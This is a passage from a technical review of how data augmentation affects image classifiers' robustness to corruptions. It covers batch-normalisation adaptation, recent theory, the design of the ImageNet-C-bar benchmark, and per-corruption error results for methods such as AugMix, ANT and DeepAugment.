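Part of the benefit of augmentation may come from a simple adjustment inside the network. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature z so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$\hat{z}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the network records the mean and standard deviation of every feature, and it reuses these values at test time. A corruption can shift the features so that the recorded values no longer fit, and every later layer then receives badly scaled inputs.

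Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the recorded values with ones calculated from corrupted images. This requires no labels and leaves the network's learned weights unchanged. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. With batches of eight corrupted images, the mCE was 65.0 when the researchers blended the new values with the old ones, and with a single image it was 71.4.

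This method adapts a network to the test corruption itself, which augmentation is not supposed to do. Mintun and colleagues therefore took a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, recalculated its normalisation values using only images altered by each augmentation scheme, and tested it on the corruptions without further training. MSD still correlated strongly with error, although less strongly than when they trained networks on the augmentations from scratch. Augmentations similar to the corruptions thus seem to help partly by giving the network suitable normalisation values.

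This can't be the whole explanation. If augmentation worked only by correcting these values, correcting them again should do little for a network already trained with augmentation. Yet Schneider and colleagues' adjustment lowered the mCE of an AugMix network by 14.3 points, almost as much as the 14.5 points for the ordinary ResNet-50. The gains were smaller but still large for ANT (9.8 points) and DeepAugment (10.9 points). Networks without batch normalisation also struggle with corruptions. Two versions of ResNet-50 without it scored 72.0 and 72.4, only a little better than the unadjusted original.

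The size of the effect also depends on the training data. The adjustment did not improve networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

### Does recent theory agree?

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 mostly explains why augmentation should help in general. These explanations depend little on how similar the augmentation is to the test corruption.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, analysed training with noise. The loss L measures how wrong a network's answer is. For Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ, the average loss on noisy images is approximately

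$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(x+\delta)\right]\approx \mathbb{E}\left[L(x)\right]+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Tr}(H_x)\right]$$

The last term measures how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change. When the noise averages to zero, the effect of the slope cancels out and only the curvature remains, so training on such noise favours networks whose loss changes smoothly around each image. Impulse noise does not average to zero, so a slope term remains. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this term as a penalty on sensitivity to the input.

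Smoothness of this kind could help with many small changes, whether or not they look like noise. Wiemann and colleagues report improvements on ImageNet-C and also on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other artistic renditions, where resemblance to noise is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and in some of their training, impulse noise replaced up to 65% of the pixels. Smoothness also doesn't explain why training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on the contrast corruption by 25 points in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

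*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues that augmentation helps when it produces many images close to the original. Training on such images leads to a flat minimum, where small changes to the network's weights barely increase the loss. The paper derives an upper limit on the error under changed conditions. This limit includes the difference between the original training images and the test images, but not the distance between the augmentations and the test corruption. Two augmentation methods that cover the images close to the original equally well should therefore help about equally.

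The paper's experiments give the theory mixed support. On the CIFAR datasets, DeepAugment produced almost no images close to the originals and slightly raised the error on corrupted images, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, 1.13% of AugMix's images and 1.10% of DeepAugment's were within a fixed distance of the original, yet AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 0.03 points and DeepAugment lowered it by 12.69. Something other than closeness to the original must explain the difference, and resemblance to the test corruptions is one possibility.

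Other theories concern ordinary test images, so they bear on corruptions only indirectly:

- Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, studied a small network and images in which each class has two telltale features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. Ordinary training can settle on one of them. Augmentation that sometimes hides a feature forces the network to learn both, and mixing images makes it more tolerant of random noise.
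- Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, proved for some classical estimation methods that a small random subset of transformations can be as useful as the full set. This parallels the finding that 1,000 AugMix transformations do as well as millions. However, the proof covers exact symmetries, such as rotations, which can always be undone. Blur and noise destroy information.
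- Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, derived a trade-off in the strength of augmentation. Weak transformations do little to prevent overfitting, and strong ones move the training images too far from real ones.

The general theories are compatible with the similarity account, because augmentation can make a network better in general and also prepare it for particular corruptions. But they don't easily explain why the gains are uneven, for example why training with shifts helps with motion blur while training with colour changes does not. Similarity explains this unevenness well, but it explains less about the results on brightness or JPEG compression.

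If the gains come from a general improvement in robustness, they should carry over largely intact to corruptions that look nothing like the usual ones, but if they depend on training images resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink. Mintun and colleagues found that the gains shrank on ImageNet-C-bar for every augmentation method they tested, though the strength of this evidence depends on how they chose the new corruptions.

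## How was a set of dissimilar corruptions chosen?

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar by using a computer search to choose ten corruptions from a pool of 30. They wanted the ten to be as far as possible from the ImageNet-C corruptions in the transform feature space, but about as hard as those corruptions for an ordinary classifier. The result also depends on which corruptions the researchers put in the pool and how strong they made each one.

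### The selection procedure

The 30 candidates come from JH Labs and Filterpedia, two public collections of image filters and noise generators. They include warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and patterns that cover part of the picture. Muthukumar and colleagues describe them as "real-world corruptions", though many are visual effects that a camera would not produce by accident, such as bleach bypass, which imitates a way of developing film.

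The procedure has eight steps. The baseline in these steps is a network trained with only the default augmentation.

1. Adapt the 30 corruptions and give each one ten severities. Keep the image recognisable to people at every severity, and roughly match the distribution of baseline errors on ImageNet-C.
2. For each corruption, form groups of five severities. Within a group, the baseline's errors should be about as spread out as they are across the five severities of ImageNet-C.
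3. Combine groups from ten different corruptions into a candidate set. Accept the set only if the baseline's average error on it is within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
4. Sample 100,000 such sets.
5. Calculate the distance of each set from ImageNet-C.
6. Work out how much each corruption shifts this distance, on average, when a set includes it.
7. Repeat the whole search, ten times for CIFAR-10 and five times for ImageNet. Average the results and keep the ten corruptions that add the most distance.
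8. Several versions of the final set may exist, with the same corruptions at different severities. Keep the version with the baseline error closest to that on ImageNet-C.

In step 2, each group is centred on a severity from 3 to 8. Mintun and colleagues count seven groups per corruption, although there are only six such centres.

Sampling is necessary because there are too many possible sets to check. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten corruptions from 30. With six severity groups for each corruption, the total is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵, before excluding sets that don't meet the error limit. Mintun and colleagues started with the 142,506 possible sets of five corruptions. For each set, they randomly picked severities that met the error limit, if any existed. They then joined random pairs of these sets that had no corruption in common, since a set of ten meets the limit if both halves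 do.

The distance of a candidate set from ImageNet-C is

$$D(N)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{n\in N}\ \min_{b\in B}\ \text{MMD}(n,b)$$

Here N is the candidate set and B is ImageNet-C. Each member is one corruption at one severity, so N has 50 members and B has 75. The formula takes the MMD from each member of N to the nearest member of B, then averages the 50 results. MMD is the distance between the averages of two groups of transformations. Without the minimum, a new corruption almost identical to Gaussian noise could still score well because it is far from fog, snow and blur.

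The score is a plain average, so a corruption affects it mostly through its own distance from ImageNet-C. The ranking in step 6 should therefore be close to a ranking of the 30 corruptions by their individual distances. Searching over whole sets matters mainly because the error limit restricts which severities can appear together.

Mintun and colleagues did not use random colour changes when training the network that supplied the ImageNet features. Such changes might have made colour corruptions seem closer to ImageNet-C than they should.

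Testing a network on one ImageNet corruption at one severity took up to six hours on 80 processors, and measuring the distance took about a fifth as long. The pool has 300 combinations of corruption and severity, so a much larger pool would have taken a lot of computing time.

### Why the difficulty has to match

Harder corruptions tend to be further from ImageNet-C. A very mild corruption barely changes a network's features, so it lies close to zero in the transform feature space, and making it stronger usually moves it further out. Mintun and colleagues expected that choosing corruptions by distance alone would pick the hardest ones at their highest severities. The new set would then be far from ImageNet-C because it did more damage, even if the kind of damage was similar.

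Equal difficulty also makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an augmentation method lowers the error from 58% to 49% on ImageNet-C, but only from 80% to 75% on a harder set. The smaller gain might mean that the method doesn't help with unfamiliar corruptions, or that the harder images are too badly damaged for any method to help much. If the baseline error is 58% on both sets, the second explanation is less likely.

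The average error rates match closely. The baseline ResNet-50 misclassified 58.1% of the images in ImageNet-C and 57.7% of those in ImageNet-C-bar. On the small-image sets, the baseline WideResNet misclassified 27.0% and 27.1%.

The individual corruptions still differ widely in difficulty. The baseline error is 34.3% on Perlin noise and 37.5% on brown noise, but 79.0% on single frequency and 84.7% on concentric sine waves. A method that helps only with the easier corruptions has less error to remove than one that helps with the harder ones, and matching the average doesn't correct for this.

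The match also applies to one baseline network per dataset. A different type of network might have a higher error on one set than on the other even without extra augmentation, so researchers who use another network should report its baseline error on both. Mintun and colleagues corrupted the images in memory, so their versions lack the JPEG compression of the released ImageNet-C files. They warn that this difference can affect results, especially for corruptions that change fine detail.

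### Why the rule came before the results

Mintun and colleagues selected the corruptions using no augmentation beyond the default, and say they fixed the method before looking at how the augmented networks performed. Without these precautions, a researcher could make augmentation appear to fail on new corruptions by picking the ten with the smallest gains, even if it helped as much with new corruptions as with old ones on average.

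This can happen without any intention to mislead. A researcher who has seen the results might find good reasons to loosen the error limit or drop an odd-looking corruption, and might accept those reasons more readily when the change gives the expected answer. Fixing the rule first prevents this in the search, but not in the choice of the 30 candidates. The researchers chose those by hand, knowing what kinds of images the common augmentation methods produce.

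The search also maximises distance only from the ImageNet-C corruptions, not from the augmentations, so a new corruption can still resemble something in a network's training images. Mintun and colleagues point out that AutoAugment's geometric operations leave empty areas in an image, much like the areas that the checkerboard corruption hides. Leaving the augmentations out of the search makes the benchmark a fairer test, because an augmentation method could still do well on it.

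### What the corruptions look like

The ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are:

| Corruption | Appearance |
|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | Small dark specks spread evenly over the picture |
| Plasma noise | Smooth, swirling bands of colour |
| Checkerboard | Squares that hide parts of the picture in a checkerboard pattern |
| Concentric sine waves | Light and dark rings around a point, like ripples on a pond |
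| Single frequency | Regular light and dark stripes |
| Brown noise | Soft, blotchy noise, coarser than ordinary camera grain |
| Perlin noise | Cloud-like light and dark patches |
| Sparkles | Bright, star-like bursts |
| Inverse sparkles | As the name suggests, sparkles with light and dark reversed |
| Caustic refraction | Bending and bright patterns, as if seen through rippling water |

Some papers use slightly different names. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024), for example, lists brownish noise, checkerboard cutout and single frequency greyscale.

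Several names come from computer graphics. *Blue-noise sampling for human retinal cone spatial distribution modeling* (2019) uses blue noise to mean an even spread of points with no visible structure. Points placed at random would leave clumps and gaps, and points on a grid would form a pattern. Brown noise is named after Brownian motion, and most of its strength is in low frequencies, which gives it broad blotches. Perlin noise is often used to draw artificial clouds, and Flying Meat's software manual, *Generators, Gradients, & Halftone Effect*, lists that use. Caustics are the patterns that light makes when a curved surface bends or reflects it. The example in the manual for Boris FX's *S_Caustics* is the bottom of a swimming pool in bright sunlight.

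CIFAR-10-C-bar comes from the same pool of 30, but Mintun and colleagues ran the search again with CIFAR-10 images and a network trained on them. The two sets share blue noise sample, brown noise, checkerboard, sparkles and inverse sparkles. The other five corruptions in the small-image set are:

- circular motion blur, which smears the picture along arcs, as if the camera had rotated
- lines, which covers the picture with lines
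- pinch and twirl, which squeezes and twists the picture
- ripple, which makes straight edges wavy
- transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that leaves coloured fringes because the colours do not line up.

Some of these five ranked low in the ImageNet search. Lines and circular motion blur appear to have come 12th and 13th out of 30, just outside the chosen ten. Transverse chromatic aberration, pinch and twirl, and ripple appear to have come 21st, 25th and 26th. A corruption can thus be among the most dissimilar on one dataset and among the least dissimilar on another, because dissimilarity depends on the images and network used to measure it as well as on the corruption.

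### Similar corruptions within the new set

The score rewards distance from ImageNet-C but not distance among the new corruptions. An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the old benchmark has two corruptions, at (4, 0) and (0, 3), and the new one will also have two:

| New set | Positions | Distance to nearest old corruption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | (−5, 0) and (−5, 0.1) | 5.83 and 5.78 | 5.8 |
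| Varied | (−5, 0) and (0, −2) | 5.83 and 4.47 | 5.2 |

The near-duplicates are chosen, although the second adds almost nothing to the test. A search could avoid this by choosing corruptions one at a time, each as far as possible from both ImageNet-C and the new corruptions already chosen.

ImageNet-C-bar has several groups of related corruptions. One group is sparkles and inverse sparkles, and another is two wave patterns (single frequency and concentric sine waves). Brown noise, Perlin noise and plasma noise are all smooth random patterns. Each of the ten corruptions counts equally in the average error, so a method that handles one of these groups well gets credit two or three times.

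However, a network's error can differ greatly between related corruptions. On ImageNet, the baseline error is 32.4% on one of the two sparkle corruptions and 76.7% on the other. Versions of the paper differ on which is which, but on CIFAR-10 inverse sparkles is harder, with an error of 43.3% against 21.0%. This could be because one of them covers more of the picture, or because the network reacts differently to dark and bright shapes.

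### Errors in the distance measure

Any fault in the transform feature space also affects the selection. Blue noise sample, for example, entered the set even though it resembles impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest this may be because one has dark pixels and the other bright ones. However, *VITA* (2022) describes impulse noise as a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters both white and black specks, so the two corruptions may be even more alike than that explanation implies. Plain blue noise, by contrast, appears to have come 29th out of 30, so it was close to ImageNet-C by this measure. Because blue noise sample resembles impulse noise, a gain on it is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions than a gain on most of the other nine.

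The measure can also miss unusual corruptions. When a corruption's effects differ from photograph to photograph, they partly cancel and their average is near zero. The mildest severities in ImageNet-C, some of which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as "negligible", are also near zero, so the formula would give the new corruption a small distance. This might help explain why neither of the new sets includes hue shift, colour balance, pseudocolour or technicolour, since a colour change can affect a red car and a green field quite differently. Another possible explanation is that colour changes are similar to corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness.

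### Can people still recognise the images?

A corruption benchmark is only useful if the corrupted images still match their labels. Mintun and colleagues designed the corruptions to leave images recognisable at all ten severities, but they relied on their own judgement and report no test with other people. Muthukumar and colleagues later classed common corruptions in general as "safe", meaning that they preserve the correct label, but this is still an assumption for ImageNet-C-bar.

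The assumption matters most for the hardest corruptions. The baseline network misclassifies 84.7% of the images with concentric sine waves. That is a serious weakness if people can name nearly all of them, but if people struggle too, part of the error comes from information that the corruption has destroyed. ImageNet makes this harder to judge because many of its 1,000 classes are very similar. A person might see a dog behind the rings but be unable to tell its breed. ImageNet-C has the same problem, since Hendrycks and Dietterich describe its severities as ranging up to "pulverizing".

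Researchers could check whether people still recognize the corrupted images by running a study like that of Shen and colleagues, who collected about 70,000 human answers on images with 14 corruptions, or roughly 5,000 per corruption. They never showed anyone the same photograph twice, clean or corrupted, because the person might remember the answer. At the same rate, a study of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar would need about 50,000 answers. However, their participants chose among only 16 broad categories, so a similar study would show whether people can still recognize a dog, but not whether they can identify its breed.

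### The limits of a pool of 30

The search selected the ten most dissimilar corruptions from a pool of 30, but more unusual ones may well exist outside that pool. The last few choices were also somewhat arbitrary. On ImageNet, sparkles appears to have ranked tenth and caustic noise eleventh, and a slightly different feature network might have reversed them.

The pool also affects which kinds of corruption dominate the benchmark. Nine of the 30 candidates have "noise" in their names or overlay regular waves, and six of those nine are in ImageNet-C-bar. A pool with more lens faults, sensor errors or transmission errors could have produced a quite different benchmark under the same rule.

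## How did models do on the dissimilar corruptions?

All seven augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested beat the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar, but by less than on ImageNet-C. The table gives raw error percentages for ResNet-50 networks. The gain is how many percentage points lower a method's error is than the baseline's, and the last column is the share of the ImageNet-C gain that remains on ImageNet-C-bar.

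| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
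| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian have nearly equal gains on ImageNet-C, 8.9 and 8.8 points, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix gains 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian only 1.1. Among the seven methods, Patch Gaussian drops from fifth to last, and AutoAugment rises from last to fifth.

Most of these figures are averages over five trained networks. For ANT and the two DeepAugment rows, Mintun and colleagues used one network each, which the methods' developers had released. Those networks had different training settings, which could account for some of their gains.

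There was reason to expect Patch Gaussian to do poorly on the dissimilar corruptions, because its average position in the transform feature space is close to the noise corruptions and far from every other corruption in ImageNet-C. AutoAugment and AugMix show no such strong pattern. Rusak and colleagues had already noticed a similar problem with their own methods. They reported a second score without the noise corruptions because training with Gaussian noise or ANT "overfits to the Noise categories".

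Mintun and colleagues conclude that broad augmentation schemes transfer better to new corruptions, since a scheme that produces many kinds of images is more likely to produce some that resemble a new corruption. Stylized-ImageNet fits this less well, because they count it among the broad methods but it keeps a smaller share of its gain than ANT does. They suggest that it mostly changes texture, and so helps mainly with corruptions of fine detail, which are less common in the new set.

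### Which corruptions produced the gains?

The averages hide large differences between corruptions. These are the raw errors on each of the ten, in percent:

| Corruption | Baseline | AutoAugment | Stylized | AugMix | Patch Gaussian | ANT | DeepAugment | DeepAugment with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 34.9 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
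| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 86.5 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.7 |
| Single frequency | 79.0 | 78.8 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 63.7 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 34.5 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 35.2 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
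| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 39.8 |

The sparkles and inverse sparkles rows follow the paper's main text because its appendix swaps the two headings. *PixMix* (2021), a paper on a later augmentation method, confirms the main text's labels with an independent test, in which the baseline's error is 38% on sparkles and 78% on inverse sparkles.

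AugMix lowers the error on blue noise sample by 25.4 points, nearly half of the 52.8 points it gains across all ten corruptions combined. But blue noise sample may not count as dissimilar, because it resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C. AugMix gains another 20 points on the two regular wave patterns, single frequency and concentric sine waves. These three corruptions account for 86% of AugMix's total gain and 98% of DeepAugment's. No method helps much on inverse sparkles. The best one lowers the error by 2.4 points and still misclassifies about three-quarters of the images.

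ANT's results are the most uneven. It gains 32.8 points on blue noise sample and 15.3 on single frequency, but does worse than the baseline on six of the ten corruptions, including plasma noise and brown noise. Patch Gaussian also does worse on those two. The frequency explanation would predict this, because Yin and colleagues found that training on noise makes a network rely more on broad patterns, which both corruptions disturb. ANT also does 7.5 points worse than the baseline on checkerboard, which is harder to explain this way.

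### How much do the averages depend on a few corruptions?

Mintun and colleagues recalculated some of the averages without the blue noise sample and checkerboard corruptions. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had looked useful on all ten corruptions, but on the remaining eight their errors were 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the baseline's 57.4%. AugMix did somewhat better, at 54.3%.

The case for dropping blue noise sample is stronger than for dropping checkerboard. One could have objected to blue noise sample before seeing any results, whereas checkerboard stands out mainly because AutoAugment does well on it. Removing checkerboard makes AutoAugment look worse and ANT look better. ANT's gain is 0.6 points with only blue noise sample removed and 1.6 points with both removed.

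A standard error gives a rough idea of how much an average gain might change with a different choice of corruptions. In the order of the table above, AugMix's ten gains are 25.4, −0.5, 3.3, 8.4, 11.6, −1.3, 1.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 3.6 points. Their mean is 5.3, and their median, the midpoint of the sorted list, is only 2.6. The standard deviation s measures how widely the gains d are spread around their mean:

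$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(d_i-\bar d\right)^2}\approx 8.2$$

Dividing by the square root of the number of corruptions gives the standard error of the mean:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}\approx\frac{8.2}{3.16}\approx 2.6$$

The usual 95% interval for ten values extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, which here is from about −0.6 to 11.1 points. So the ten corruptions alone can't quite rule out that AugMix has no average benefit on corruptions of this kind. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

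| Training | Mean gain | Median gain | Standard error | Mean gain without blue noise sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 1.9 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| AugMix | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| ANT | 3.8 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| DeepAugment | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 9.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

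These standard errors are much larger than the variation between training runs. For the baseline and the four methods with five trained networks each, the standard deviation of the average error on ImageNet-C-bar was 0.2 to 0.4 points. Training more networks would therefore give a more precise score on these ten corruptions but little information about performance on other corruptions.

Even the standard errors are probably too small. The formula assumes ten independent draws from a larger population of corruptions, but ImageNet-C-bar contains several groups of related corruptions. Its corruptions were also the most dissimilar in their pool, so they don't represent corruptions in general.

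It is better to rank two methods by comparing their errors on each corruption, because both were tested on the same ten. AugMix's error is 4.2 points lower than Patch Gaussian's on average, with a standard error of 1.7, and is lower on nine of the ten corruptions, so that ranking looks fairly reliable. AugMix's lead over ANT is 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.5, so a different set of dissimilar corruptions could easily reverse it. AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet are effectively tied, with a difference of 0.1 points.

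How much the gains shrank is also uncertain, for the same reason. Patch Gaussian's gain falls by 7.7 points, far more than its standard error of 0.9. AugMix's falls by 3.6 points, and its standard error is 2.6 even before counting the uncertainty from the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Taken alone, AugMix's drop could be due to which corruptions happened to be chosen for the new set. The gains shrank for all seven methods, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods were all tested on the same ten corruptions.

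### Results on small images

Mintun and colleagues tested three methods on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-40-2 networks and averaged the results over ten training runs. The first two rows give the average raw errors, and the rest give the error on each corruption in CIFAR-10-C-bar.

| Test images | Baseline | AutoAugment | AugMix | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C average | 27.0 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 17.0 |
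| CIFAR-10-C-bar average | 27.1 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 23.8 |
| Blue noise sample | 42.9 | 17.7 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Brown noise | 27.2 | 17.5 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| Checkerboard | 23.3 | 17.6 | 13.4 | 21.6 |
| Circular motion blur | 11.8 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| Inverse sparkles | 43.3 | 40.4 | 30.3 | 35.4 |
| Lines | 26.2 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Pinch and twirl | 11.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Ripple | 21.6 | 23.5 | 12.1 | 21.5 |
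| Sparkles | 21.0 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Transverse chromatic aberration | 42.9 | 31.8 | 19.2 | 59.5 |

AugMix's error is 4.9 points higher on the new set than on the old one. The paper's main table lists the increase as 5.9, but the two averages differ by 4.9, which is also the figure in the official supplement.

The methods keep more of their gains here than on ImageNet. AutoAugment keeps 80%, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%. AugMix's improvement is also more evenly spread, with a lower error than the baseline on nine of the ten corruptions and a median gain of 8.9 points. Patch Gaussian's gain again comes from a single corruption, blue noise sample, where its error falls by 33.9 points. That is slightly more than its net gain summed over all ten, so on average it does no better than the baseline on the other nine. Its error on transverse chromatic aberration rises by 16.6 points.

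Mintun and colleagues also repeated their experiment with 512 augmentation schemes on these corruptions. The distance from a scheme to a corruption (the MSD) still correlated strongly with error for many corruptions, but only weakly for some, such as inverse sparkles. This supports the idea that similarity between augmentations and corruptions explains the uneven gains.

### Did the results hold up in another test?

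*PixMix* tests three of the same augmentation methods, also with a ResNet-50 but with different training settings. On ImageNet-C-bar, the baseline had an error of 61.0%, AutoAugment 58.0%, Stylized-ImageNet 57.6% and AugMix 56.5%. AugMix did best of the three in both studies, while AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet swapped places, as one would expect if the two perform about equally.

AugMix's average gain was 4.5 points, close to the earlier 5.3, but it was spread more evenly across the corruptions. AugMix lowered the error on all ten, and blue noise sample, where the error fell from 62% to 51%, accounted for only about a quarter of the total gain. The standard error across the ten corruptions was 0.9 points, compared with 2.6 earlier. The more even spread makes it more likely that AugMix helps with unfamiliar corruptions in general. The difference between the two results also means that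 how much a method helps on each corruption depends partly on how the network was trained, so small differences in the 2021 table deserve little weight.

Mintun and colleagues suggested that AutoAugment does well on checkerboard because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the image. The later test casts some doubt on this explanation. AutoAugment lowered the checkerboard error from 55% to 49%, but so did mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs and leaves no empty areas.

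On CIFAR-10, with a wider network, AugMix gained 14.0 points on the old corruptions and 10.0 on the new ones. It kept 71% of its gain, almost exactly the share in the first study. Some other methods gained more on the new corruptions than on the old ones. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, gained 0.5 points on the old set and 1.9 on the new one. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, AutoAugment gained 3.0 points on the old set and 5.2 on the new one, although the baseline errors there, 50.0% and 52.0%, do not match as closely.

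### Is the new set simply harder?

The baseline, an ordinary ResNet-50, has nearly the same error on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. ImageNet-C-bar might still be harder to improve on, for example if its corruptions destroy more of the information that a better network could use. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five published models that, in their view, do not get their robustness mainly from augmentation.

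| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs | 38.1 | 39.2 | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
| Noisy Student, also an EfficientNet-B0 | 52.1 | 52.2 | +0.1 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 | −2.8 |

Three of the five have a lower error on the new set, and the largest increase is 1.1 points. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C-bar is not harder for better networks in general. Mintun and colleagues also take it as further evidence that dissimilarity between augmentations and corruptions caused the higher errors of the seven augmentation methods. That second conclusion is less secure, because at least four of the five models were trained with strong augmentation:

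- Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, trained their networks with AutoAugment.
- Noisy Student comes from Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. One network labels a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and a second network learns from those labels while RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations, alters its training images.
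- ViT-S is probably the small transformer from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), which Mintun and colleagues cite. Its recipe combines RandAugment, mixup, random erasing and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph onto another. The paper concludes that transformers "require a strong data augmentation".
- The recipe in *ResNeSt* (2020) applies AutoAugment to every image, along with mixup and random colour changes.

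The WSL model is the exception. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, attribute its accuracy to pretraining on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images with hashtags as labels, and their main account of the training mentions no strong augmentation. Yet its error rises most on the new set. If strong augmentation of any kind made a network look better on ImageNet-C than on dissimilar corruptions, error should rise more for the strongly augmented models than for WSL.

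The kind of augmentation seems to matter more than the amount. AutoAugment had the smallest increase of the seven methods in the main comparison, at 0.7 points, and two of these five models use it. But the five models also differ in design, size and training data, and Mintun and colleagues did not test them without augmentation. We therefore cannot tell how much of each model's robustness comes from augmentation, or how much of that robustness carries over to dissimilar corruptions.

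The choice of benchmark can change which model does better. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix beats ViT-S by 3.5 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 7.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

Even with difficulty matched, the gains could have shrunk for a reason other than dissimilarity. Researchers developed several of the augmentation methods with ImageNet-C as a target, and a method that scored badly on it was less likely to be published. Methods developed and selected this way would tend to do somewhat worse on any new set of corruptions, similar or not. Mintun and colleagues don't report a test that separates the two effects, but they could have built a control set from the 20 unused corruptions in their pool by choosing the ten closest to ImageNet-C with the same average baseline error. If the gains shrank much less on that set than on ImageNet-C-bar, dissimilarity would be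 the likely cause.

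## Have newer training methods improved on the dissimilar corruptions?

Newer training methods have lowered the error on the dissimilar corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, but those designed for corruption robustness usually still improve more on ImageNet-C. Modern general-purpose training recipes help at least as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C.

PRIME, developed by Modas and colleagues, was an early sign of progress. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 55.0% on ImageNet-C and from 40.0% to 49.6% on ImageNet-C-bar. The gain on ImageNet-C-bar was 61% of the gain on ImageNet-C, about the same share as for AugMix and DeepAugment in the 2021 comparison, but it was spread more evenly. Accuracy rose on all ten corruptions, including by 12.1 points on plasma noise and 7.4 on inverse sparkles, where none of the seven earlier methods had gained more than 4. The mean gain of 9.6 points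 has a standard error of 2.5 across the ten corruptions, so it probably doesn't depend on one or two of them. In a smaller test with 100 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, the share was only 45%, and accuracy on checkerboard was 7.2 points below the baseline.

### Suppress and Diversify

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, try to make a network's first stage more stable. They measure how much a corruption h changes an internal feature z, relative to how much it changes the image x:

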